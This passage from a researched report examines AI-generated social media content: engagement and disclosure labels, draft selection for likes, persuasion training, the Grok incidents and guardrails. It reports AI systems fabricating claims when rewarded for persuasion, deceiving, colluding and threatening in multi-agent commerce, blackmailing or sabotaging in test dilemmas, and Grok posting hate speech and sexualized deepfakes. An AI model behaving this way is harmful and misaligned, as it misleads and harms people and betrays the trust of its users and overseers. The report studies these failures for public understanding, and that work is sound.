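The LinkedIn and label studies don't seem to conflict once we distinguish how AI changes a post from how people react when they believe AI was involved.

*Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 817 US adults rated professional-looking headshots. The researchers separately varied whether AI had generated the picture and whether they disclosed it as AI-generated. People rated the AI pictures as higher in quality than professional photos of the same subjects, but disclosure lowered the ratings.

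An earlier study of AI-suggested replies, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, found similarly mixed effects. Using the suggestions made people's language more positive, but people who *thought* their partner was using more of them saw that partner as less cooperative.

Differences in what readers knew about AI use explain most of the disagreement between the studies. Wu and colleagues studied posts with undisclosed AI use, so the people posting could benefit from whatever AI added with little penalty for using it. The Copenhagen experiments kept the content the same, so participants could react only to the label. Møller and colleagues' study falls in between, because the comments were unlabeled but everyone in an AI group knew that a tool was available.

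If a label disclosing AI use reduced a LinkedIn post's reactions by 7.5%, as on TikTok, the post's AI score would have to be about 0.5 higher, or half the entire scale, to make up for it. This calculation is rough, since the platforms and formats are very different and the LinkedIn association may not be causal, but a penalty of even a few percent could cancel the usual gain in reactions.

### Disclosure rules since August 2026

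Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide generative systems must make their systems' output identifiable as AI-generated, and people or organizations that use AI to make deepfakes or certain public-interest content must disclose it, according to CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet the first requirement. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026).

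The rules will probably affect images and video more than the kind of text Wu and colleagues studied. Platforms could detect a mark in an image file and label it automatically, but text may lose its mark when someone pastes it into LinkedIn. The public-interest rule also seems unlikely to cover a typical career-advice post. The law firm Reed Smith notes that deepfakes and other covered output from before August 2 don't need to be labeled retroactively.

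The effect of labels depends heavily on whether people notice them. Wessel told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make them easy to overlook, and that, according to Meta's figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with AI labels. People can notice a label without clicking on it, so this figure understates how many saw one. YouTube announced more prominent labels in May 2026, including an overlay on its short videos.

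Labeling only some AI posts could also help people who don't disclose their AI use. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), a German experiment with Instagram-style posts, found that seeing some labeled images made unlabeled ones seem slightly more authentic. The effect was about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label. If creators who disclose AI use lose likes while those who hide it gain credibility, labeling rules will reward hiding it unless platforms can detect it themselves.

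AI labels may also make people doubt accurate content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels make content seem less accurate but have few wider consequences. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that people may take a label on a picture as a sign that the accompanying information is false.

There doesn't yet seem to be a study of engagement before and after the August rules. A good one would compare how EU users and users elsewhere respond to the same posts.

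### Engagement and value to readers

Even if AI does raise engagement, readers may not be better off. One post in the LinkedIn data promises to reveal how to make money on the site and adds, "Comment 'TRUST' and I'll send it to you." Posts that asked for comments got about 60% more of them than similar posts by the same author. People who type "TRUST" are following an instruction, so their comments are little evidence of whether the post was any good. Misleading AI posts on X also get more likes than other misleading posts, which doesn't benefit the people who believe them.

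Engagement and quality can also move in opposite directions. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) report two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments but reduced engagement, so a platform that judged the summaries by engagement alone would remove them.

Length raises a similar problem. In the LinkedIn data, a post twice as long as an author's other posts got about 24% more engagement. If a chatbot doubles a post's length without adding information, the author may get some extra reactions, but everyone who finishes the post spends twice as long learning the same thing.

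## What happens when AI content is tuned for engagement

An operator who can see which AI posts get the most likes can ask the model for more posts like them. If false posts tend to get slightly more likes than true ones, this process will produce more false posts even when nobody involved wants them.

### Ten drafts, one winner

The process has four steps:

1. A model writes many drafts of a post.
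2. The operator publishes the drafts or shows them to a test audience.
3. The operator keeps whichever drafts draw the most attention.
4. The operator puts the winners into the next prompt as examples, or trains the model on them, and starts again.

Publishers tested headlines in much the same way before ChatGPT. But with a model, producing ten drafts takes hardly more effort than producing one, and the model can be trained directly on the winning ones.

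Suppose the script that complains about bus routes writes ten drafts about one town. Each draft independently has a 10% chance of including a false claim, such as the rumor about the bus depot. Suppose also that any false draft gets more attention than every true one. Then the winner is true only if all ten drafts are true:

chance that the winner is false = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The model writes falsehoods only 10% of the time, but about two-thirds of the winning posts are false.

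If the drafts are independent, 65% is an upper bound, because it assumes that a false draft wins whenever there is one. The actual rate could be lower. False drafts may have only a slight advantage, or none, since readers sometimes spot errors and react badly. Drafts from the same prompt may also share their mistakes. If the ten drafts are always either all false or all true, selection makes no difference and the winner is false 10% of the time. The operator might also check the drafts first, or guardrails might stop the model from writing the rumor.

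To see how much the size of the advantage matters, treat the contest as a raffle. Each true draft gets one ticket, and each false draft gets *w* tickets. If *k* of the ten drafts are false, then:

chance that a false draft wins = kw / (kw + 10 − k)

Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives these results:

| How often a false draft beats a true one, head to head | Chance that the best of ten is false |
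|---|---|
| 50% (no advantage) | 10% |
| 60% (w = 1.5) | 14% |
| 75% (w = 3) | 22% |
| 90% (w = 9) | 38% |
| Always | 65% |

So a modest advantage does little harm in one round. The fourth step is what lets it build up. If the next drafts are false as often as the last winners were, and the operator chooses from a large pool, an advantage of 60% multiplies the odds of falsehood by 1.5 each round. The false share then climbs from 10% to about 46% in five rounds. (This assumes that the model copies the winners perfectly and that readers never get bored with the depot.)

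Arithmetic can't tell us whether false drafts really have an advantage, or how well models learn from winners. For that we need experiments.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) put two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, through one round of this process. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two competing posts, with instructions to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts." GPT-4o-mini then played twenty readers, each of whom chose which of the two posts to like. In two similar tasks, the models wrote sales pitches for products and campaign statements for candidates.

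The researchers trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for various problems.

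These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
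| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

According to the abstract, a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both numbers come from Qwen's social media posts. The engagement figure doesn't mean 7.5% more likes. It means the trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the untrained one, 7.5 points above an even split. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

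That is still a large change, but Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama did at any stage.

Some of the other headline numbers are weaker. The reported 16.3% rise in encouragement of harmful behavior amounts to about three extra posts. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deception from the other. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

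"Disinformation" also has an unusual meaning here. A post counted as disinformation if GPT-4o found a number or other quantitative claim in it that wasn't in the source article. That would include a true statistic from elsewhere but not an invented quotation with no numbers in it. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The model's post gave no death toll before training, the correct one after rejection fine-tuning, and 80 after text feedback.

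This example suggests how the errors may arise. Readers may like specific details, so the model learns to include more of them, and it gets some wrong, such as a death toll that a vaguer post would have left out.

Selection alone doesn't seem to account for the whole rise. If readers choose between two drafts and 1.66% of drafts are false to begin with, even readers who always preferred the false draft would raise the false share of winners to only about 3.3%. Text feedback raised Qwen's rate to 4.8%. Some of the gap may be chance, since there were so few false posts, but the model may also have learned a style that makes errors more likely, rather than just copying errors from the winning posts.

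### Can simulated readers stand in for real ones?

El and Zou took their readers' biographies from a dataset of characters. The two examples they print are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Because these readers were unusual, El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

The models again became more popular, but the rise in disinformation mostly disappeared. In the social media task, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three combinations of model and training method. In the elections task, the average change was zero. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements increased with both audiences, so those findings look more reliable than the famous one about disinformation.

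Only the sales task was also tested with people. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training, and chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result of 55.9%, which shows that simulated shoppers can predict what real shoppers find appealing. Reactions on social media are harder to simulate, because real readers can look up a death toll or learn the correct one from a reply, and they may punish an account that keeps getting things wrong.

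Newer work gives some further support to simulations. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) exposed 13,835 AI agents to real posts from X and tested three ways of increasing their engagement with verified news. The researchers compared the results for one, adding more news to the feed, with those of a similar experiment on people. The effects had the same direction and a similar size relative to the amount of news added. But it is easier to predict that people will engage more with news when they see more of it than to predict whether they'll believe a false number.

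There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of the social media result with human readers.

### Training models to persuade

Studies of persuasion offer better evidence about human audiences. Persuasion differs from engagement, since a post can draw many angry comments from people it failed to convince, but selecting content for either works in much the same way.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Chatbots tried to change participants' minds on 707 political issues, and the researchers used an AI fact-checker, validated against professionals, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

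In one test, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This closely resembles the bus example, except that a program predicts the audience's reaction.

For chatbots built on Llama, choosing replies this way made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. So selection did cost some accuracy with real people, but nowhere near as much as the upper bound would allow. (If one reply in ten were false and false replies always won, 72% of the chosen replies would be false.)

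The researchers also trained Llama on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion. Training on persuasive conversations evidently doesn't have to make a model less accurate. However, many of those conversations presumably came from GPT-4o, so Llama may have been learning from a more accurate model.

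Accuracy fell much further when the researchers combined everything that helped persuasion. Under the most persuasive conditions, chatbots made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the number of claims. The chatbots seem to have made more mistakes because they made more claims, including some on subjects where they had run out of good evidence. If so, an operator could remove the errors without losing much persuasive power, but would have little reason to do so.

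These results come from conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The effects on people who scroll past a post are probably smaller.

### When fabrication pays

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success over many rounds. Their model played a prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror played by another AI. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt increased.

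Training worked very well by that measure. A stubborn juror started out 10% convinced, and the smaller of the two main models raised that by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after it. But fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. The models' written reasoning sometimes correctly listed the forbidden tactics just before the models used them. Teaching the models to recognize their own fabrications made them nearly perfect at spotting them but did little to stop them from fabricating.

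Subtracting points for each bad tactic worked better. It reduced the number of such tactics by over half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved by only about 26% or 27% with training. (Without penalties, the smaller model's had improved by about 75%.)

This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication added nothing. One possible reason is that an AI juror is easier to fool than a person. Another is that the penalties also covered coercive tactics, such as ordering the juror to change its mind, and most of the reduction came from those. The loss of persuasiveness may therefore be due more to less coercion than to less lying.

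AI models sometimes deceive without any such training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents did business with each other by email, and 12.6% of their emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Bad behavior was associated with scarcity and the other agents' behavior. A model's tendency to deceive may depend on the competition it faces as well as on what developers rewarded.

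### People and payments

On real platforms, people often select AI content for engagement themselves. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, quotes the social media researcher Petter Törnberg, who argues that payments on platforms like X already encourage people to use AI for "content that just seeks to maximize attention."

AI-generated videos can earn large sums. Dömös (2026), in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*, reports figures from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. Kapwing examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels, the top 100 in each country, and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. Together, these channels had over 63 billion views and may have been earning about $117 million a year. That is an estimated average of roughly $420,000 per channel, though a few very large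 channels probably earn much of the total. Kapwing also found that AI slop made up more than 20% of what YouTube's algorithm showed to new viewers.

On Facebook, this kind of selection often seems to produce sentimental content. *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest, who collected 146 AI-generated images from 12 Facebook pages that behaved like content farms. The images had to show visible signs of AI, such as extra fingers, and then score at least 60% on an AI detector. The posts had 11,547 comments, of which 9,082 remained after Miskolczi removed those that appeared to come from bots.

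Many images showed elderly couples celebrating long marriages, people in poverty or children whose birthdays everyone had supposedly forgotten. Commenters offered prayers and birthday wishes to people who didn't exist. Images about ethnic conflict met with more skepticism and argument. An operator who kept whatever got the warmest response would end up posting more sentimental images and fewer about ethnic conflict.

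Miskolczi was surprised that crude images got such strong reactions, but the selection method favored them because its first check excluded pictures without visible errors. The study also can't show that AI images get more sympathy than human-made ones, since it included only AI images. It does suggest that a false post can succeed without convincing everyone, because earlier comments made an image look genuine to later readers and some people commented mainly for company.

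The posts are friendly but misleading, and the pages use people's kindness to sell advertising.

### Cutting off the money

YouTube has tried several times to stop creators from earning money on mass-produced videos. In July 2025, it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule covered mass production. Creators could still earn money from original videos made with AI tools, according to PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes*.

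A year later YouTube renamed the rule again, to "Generic or Repetitive Content," Tubefilter reports. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026) lists three kinds of video that YouTube said can cost a channel its income: low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI personas discuss sensitive subjects. YouTube says this clarified existing rules without changing them, according to Southern's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (2026).

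The second category, emotional manipulation, is the most interesting because selecting for engagement can produce it whether or not a video involves AI. It's also the hardest to judge, because a forgotten birthday is a fair subject for a short film, and it isn't obvious where a sad story becomes manipulative.

*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views in a crackdown on AI slop. Human creators who never show their faces say the crackdown hurts them too. YouTube is also testing surveys that ask viewers about AI slop. These could give the company a measure of quality that doesn't depend on clicks, although viewers who love an AI-generated character may rate it highly.

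*YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in December 2026, YouTube began excluding fully AI-generated music from its payouts of subscription revenue. This leaves more of that revenue for human musicians. The rule also gives uploaders a reason to add a few seconds of human singing, so its effect depends heavily on how YouTube defines "fully."

Payment rules work only on people who want the platform's money. They do little to stop people selling a product or spreading propaganda, and a video that earns nothing can still spread. There doesn't seem to be a study yet of whether YouTube's changes reduced views of mass-produced AI videos.

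### Without engagement ranking

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that removing ranking systems would be enough to solve the problem, even if those systems are what reward attention-seeking posts.

They simulated a network of 500 AI agents with personalities based on respondents to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated El and Zou's readers, generated most of the agents' choices, but two other models produced similar patterns.

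The network soon divided by party. On a scale from −1 (people follow only their own side) to +1 (only the other side), the average was −0.84, which corresponds to about 92% of follows staying within a group. Attention was also very unequal, with 10% of posts getting 90% of the reposts.

In Larooij and Törnberg's study, half of each agent's feed consisted of popular posts by accounts it didn't follow, so their claim that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms is a little misleading. Their chronological version, which replaced those popular posts with recent ones, is a better test. The agents still mostly followed accounts on their own political side. Attention was spread far more equally, but the link between extreme politics and influence grew stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more.

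That link was weak to begin with. The correlation between an agent's partisanship and its number of followers was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. The simulation didn't measure whether posts were false or rude. AI agents with a party label in their instructions may also act more partisan than people, although hiding the agents' biographies from one another made little difference. The researchers call the findings a starting point.

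The simulation supports the idea that people's own choices about what to share can reward divisive material, so an operator who tunes posts to get reposts could succeed even on a chronological feed.

However, the most successful post got an average of only 57 reposts in the chronological version, compared with about 243 in the original. There is therefore less to gain from writing ten drafts to find the most successful one.

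Platforms could also keep ranking posts but change the formula. X's basic score adds up predicted reactions, so many quick likes can make up for a lack of thoughtful responses. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) argues that this helps misinformation spread. The paper simulated X's ranking system, adjusted the simulation to match posts about the 2024 US election, and added a rule that lowers a post's score unless the system expects enough thoughtful responses. In the simulation, less credible posts then got less exposure, with no loss of overall engagement.

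On a real platform, operators would adapt to the new rule. Some might tune their posts to start better discussions, but others might use a second set of AI accounts to write the thoughtful responses.

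## What guardrails and training do to AI posts

A model's developer has usually determined much of what AI posts are like before operators choose what to ask for or platforms choose what to promote. Training and guardrails are probably the main reason AI text is polite. Developers can also weaken them, sometimes with a few lines of instructions, and a chatbot that posts publicly may then produce hate speech within hours.

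### From request to post

Suppose the resident asks a chatbot for a savage post about the transport committee. Five layers shape what she gets.

A model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. That text includes insults and conspiracy theories as well as encyclopedias, so a pretrained model can produce all of them. Pretraining also supplies most of the model's knowledge. But it rewards likely text, which isn't always true, and a made-up passenger number can look as likely as the real one.

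Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. Raters mark down slurs and threats, so toxicity should fall a lot. Falsehood is harder to train away. A rater can tell that a post is rude by reading it, but she has to look up a passenger number to check it, and if she doesn't, she may reward a confident mistake.

Character training aims to give a model values that hold across many requests, including ones the developer never thought of. A model with an honest character might write a savage post about a transport committee without inventing a bribe, even though no rule covers that case. Character training is weakest when someone asks the model to play a person with a different character.

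System instructions are text that a developer or operator places ahead of the user's request. They can forbid slurs or require sources, and changing them takes minutes rather than weeks. That makes them useful in an emergency, but one careless edit can change every answer at once.

Finally, output filters check the finished answer and block it if it breaks a rule. They work best when the problem is visible in the output, as with slurs or nudity. The rumor about the bus depot would probably pass, since nothing in its wording shows that it's false. A filter that checks one post at a time also can't detect that the same operator has requested forty of them.

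All of these layers except pretraining reduce rudeness more easily than falsehood. So it isn't surprising that AI text is clearly less toxic than human text in most comparisons, while the evidence on accuracy is much less clear.

### Mild by default

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, the July 2025 experiment in which models imitated real X users, shows how much that mildness depends on the prompt.

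The researchers started with 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US election and picked 1,186 users with at least 50 tweets each. Six models, a smaller and a larger one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, wrote replies of up to 100 characters to tweets those users had answered. One version of the prompt included only a score for the user's politics, while the other included the username, bio and 30 of the user's tweets.

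The models wrote few toxic replies when they saw only the political score, and more when they saw the user's tweets. With the tweets in the prompt, Google's two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, exceeded the human rate of about 5%. (A reply counted as toxic if it scored above 0.6 on Perspective.)

The researchers also ranked each reply against the 30 tweets in its prompt:

toxicity percentile = number of the 30 tweets that are no more toxic than the reply / 30

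If a model imitated a user's usual toxicity perfectly, its replies would be equally likely to fall at any toxicity rank among the 30 tweets in the prompt, and only about one in 31 would be more toxic than all of them. Nearly all the models produced replies that ranked in the upper half more often than the lower, and this tendency was often stronger in the larger versions. Replies from Google's models were spread fairly evenly across the ranks, except that an unusual number were at least as toxic as any tweet in the prompt.

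A reply can rank at a high percentile without being toxic, because even a gentle person's rudest tweets may be gentle. The test also compares the model's reply with the person's other tweets rather than with their actual reply to the same post. If people are ruder when they answer political posts than when they write their own, even a perfect imitation would tend to rank in the upper half.

Still, the models exaggerated other things too. Only about 4% of the human tweets contained a hashtag and 13% an emoji, while over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral when it was given only their political scores, compared with 13% when it was given their tweets. The models seem to have exaggerated whatever stood out in a person's writing, which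 for some users was presumably hostility.

In the Reddit simulation, by contrast, giving GPT-5.2 personas and sample comments barely changed its toxicity. Those agents saw five comments by people with a general writing style, and many were discussing games or relationships, while the X agents saw 30 political tweets by one particular person. GPT-5.2 is also a newer model than the one used for X, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

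A low toxicity score under a neutral prompt reflects a model's default behavior. A different prompt can change the score substantially, even without requesting abuse.

### The same request to different models

The X experiment also compares developers, because all six models replied to the same tweets with the same prompts. No model was best at both avoiding toxicity and reproducing users' real political leanings. Google's models became the most toxic when the prompt included a user's history. With that prompt, the larger Gemini model came closest to users' real leanings, while the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models exaggerated them.

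Models are also hard to rank on falsehood. In the experiment that trained models to win likes, Llama's posts contained unsupported figures more than four times as often as Qwen's before that training, although both models worked from the same articles. In the Stanford test, Grok 4 did far better than GPT-5 on questions that contained a false detail.

Yet Grok is also the chatbot with the most notorious record of hate speech. A model can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. Audits of finished chatbots also can't separate the effects of a model's training from those of its search tools and system instructions, which developers can change without retraining the model. Grok's history shows that the instructions alone can have a large effect.

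### Sixteen hours in July

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when users tag it, so any bad answer goes public without a person first deciding whether to publish it.

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and concluded that three lines were responsible. The lines instructed Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging."

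According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to make answers engaging, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread. The developer optimized for engagement by asking for it in the instructions, without comparing drafts and picking winners. Models in the X experiment similarly exaggerated the tone of the text they were given.

xAI's explanation of its own failure may be incomplete. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) points to an earlier update to Grok's public instructions, made over the July 4 weekend, which told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The experts Czopek interviewed thought that Grok's training material, which includes X posts, probably also contributed. That seems right, because a model with different training, given the same three lines,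 might not have posted anything seriously offensive.

The timing favors xAI's explanation for the worst posts, which appeared within a day of the July 7 update and stopped when the company disabled the bot. An earlier incident also fits the idea that instructions can override a model's usual behavior. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to the prompt.

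Here a few sentences from the developer changed the answers everyone on X was getting, whereas a user who writes a different prompt changes only their own posts.

### The images of early 2026

Grok's next major failure involved missing safeguards rather than a stray instruction. From late December 2025, X users could use Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images, which spread on X.

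The number of sexualized images Grok produced is uncertain. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of about 3 million between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 of children. That averages more than 11,000 an hour, but the same article reports that users could at one point create and share more than 6,000 an hour, so the figures probably use different definitions or methods. Computer Weekly reports that a separate study by the nonprofit AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire." Of those people, 81% presented as women.

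Canada's privacy regulator has gone furthest in assigning blame. In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said that xAI had launched Grok without proper safeguards and that X and xAI had violated federal privacy law. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) reports that the companies disputed the findings and pointed to the content they had removed and the limits they had placed on Grok. The commissioner recommended that X suspend Grok until better protections were in place, but can't force it to. xAI agreed to some of the recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

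Britain's regulator, Ofcom, is still investigating whether X met its duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had not found a breach when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on October 14. The European Commission's investigation is also unfinished.

Safeguards added late seem to have worked only partly. In January, X announced that Grok would stop "undressing" real people where doing so is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). But Reuters reported that Grok was still generating sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

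The law professor Suzanne Vergnolle thinks X could have anticipated the problem. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three reports. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item." Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

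Many users wanted these images, so the developer wasn't the only cause. But far fewer people could have made them without a free tool built into the platform.

### How far trained character carries

If instructions are so easy to change, a model would be safer with good values that hold up under bad instructions and in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published some of the most detailed evidence on whether training can produce such values.

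Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how Claude models behaved as agents in fictional dilemmas. The scenarios gave the model a goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and it didn't carry over well to scenarios in which the model could act, for example by sending emails. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4:

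| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with better ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

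Training on the advice conversations changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself, even though in those conversations a person had the dilemma and the model only discussed it. This training also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score without a comparable improvement elsewhere, which is a reason for caution when a developer reports a good score on a benchmark it has trained for.

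Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs behaving well also carried over, cutting the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later training aimed at harmlessness.

Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model that steps out of its trained character falls back on habits from pretraining, such as how AIs behave in science fiction. A persona prompt for a fake account also gives the model a different character, so it may weaken character training in a similar way. This is a guess, since the tests involved blackmail and sabotage rather than social media posts.

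In a more recent and gloomier assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts could both be true if a few carefully chosen methods generalize and most don't. It's also hard to predict which will. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand.

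Confidence is less justified when an operator trains a model to win likes. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Training for likes could reward cheating if false or manipulative posts earn more of them.

### When anyone can retrain the model

Developers of closed models keep control of the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the system instructions and output filters and can leave them out. Any remaining protection is in the weights, which they can also change with further training.

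Changing a model's behavior through training doesn't have to be expensive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single data-center chip. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The goal was to make models safer, but there's no obvious reason making them worse would cost much more.

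Most AI posts may still reflect the developers' defaults, because someone using a chatbot to tidy a LinkedIn post has no reason to work around them. A propaganda operation has more reason to do so. Guardrails could therefore make AI posts considerably less toxic on average while doing little about the operators who worry people most.

### What guardrails cost

Guardrails can make a model give false answers. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

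A wrong answer may thwart a would-be poisoner, but it can also mislead a novelist or a worried parent whose question only sounds sinister. Unlike a refusal, it gives no sign of a problem. The researchers describe this work as preliminary, and it covers one small model in an artificial test, so we can't tell from it how often this happens in ordinary use.

Refusals also have drawbacks. The resident's savage post about the committee is legitimate political speech, and a model that will only write a softer version changes what she wanted to say. Someone who quotes threats she has received in order to condemn them may trigger the same filter as the person who sent them. But the chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated more false claims over a period when they also declined fewer questions, so reducing refusals has drawbacks too.

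Blandness is harder to attribute to guardrails. In the X experiment, small batches of model replies used a more varied vocabulary than human ones, but over many replies the models repeated themselves more than people did. A feed full of such replies might therefore feel monotonous, even though a reader would notice nothing wrong with a single one. Guardrails could contribute by ruling out ruder and odder phrasing, but the experiment didn't separate their effect from that of the rest of the models' training.

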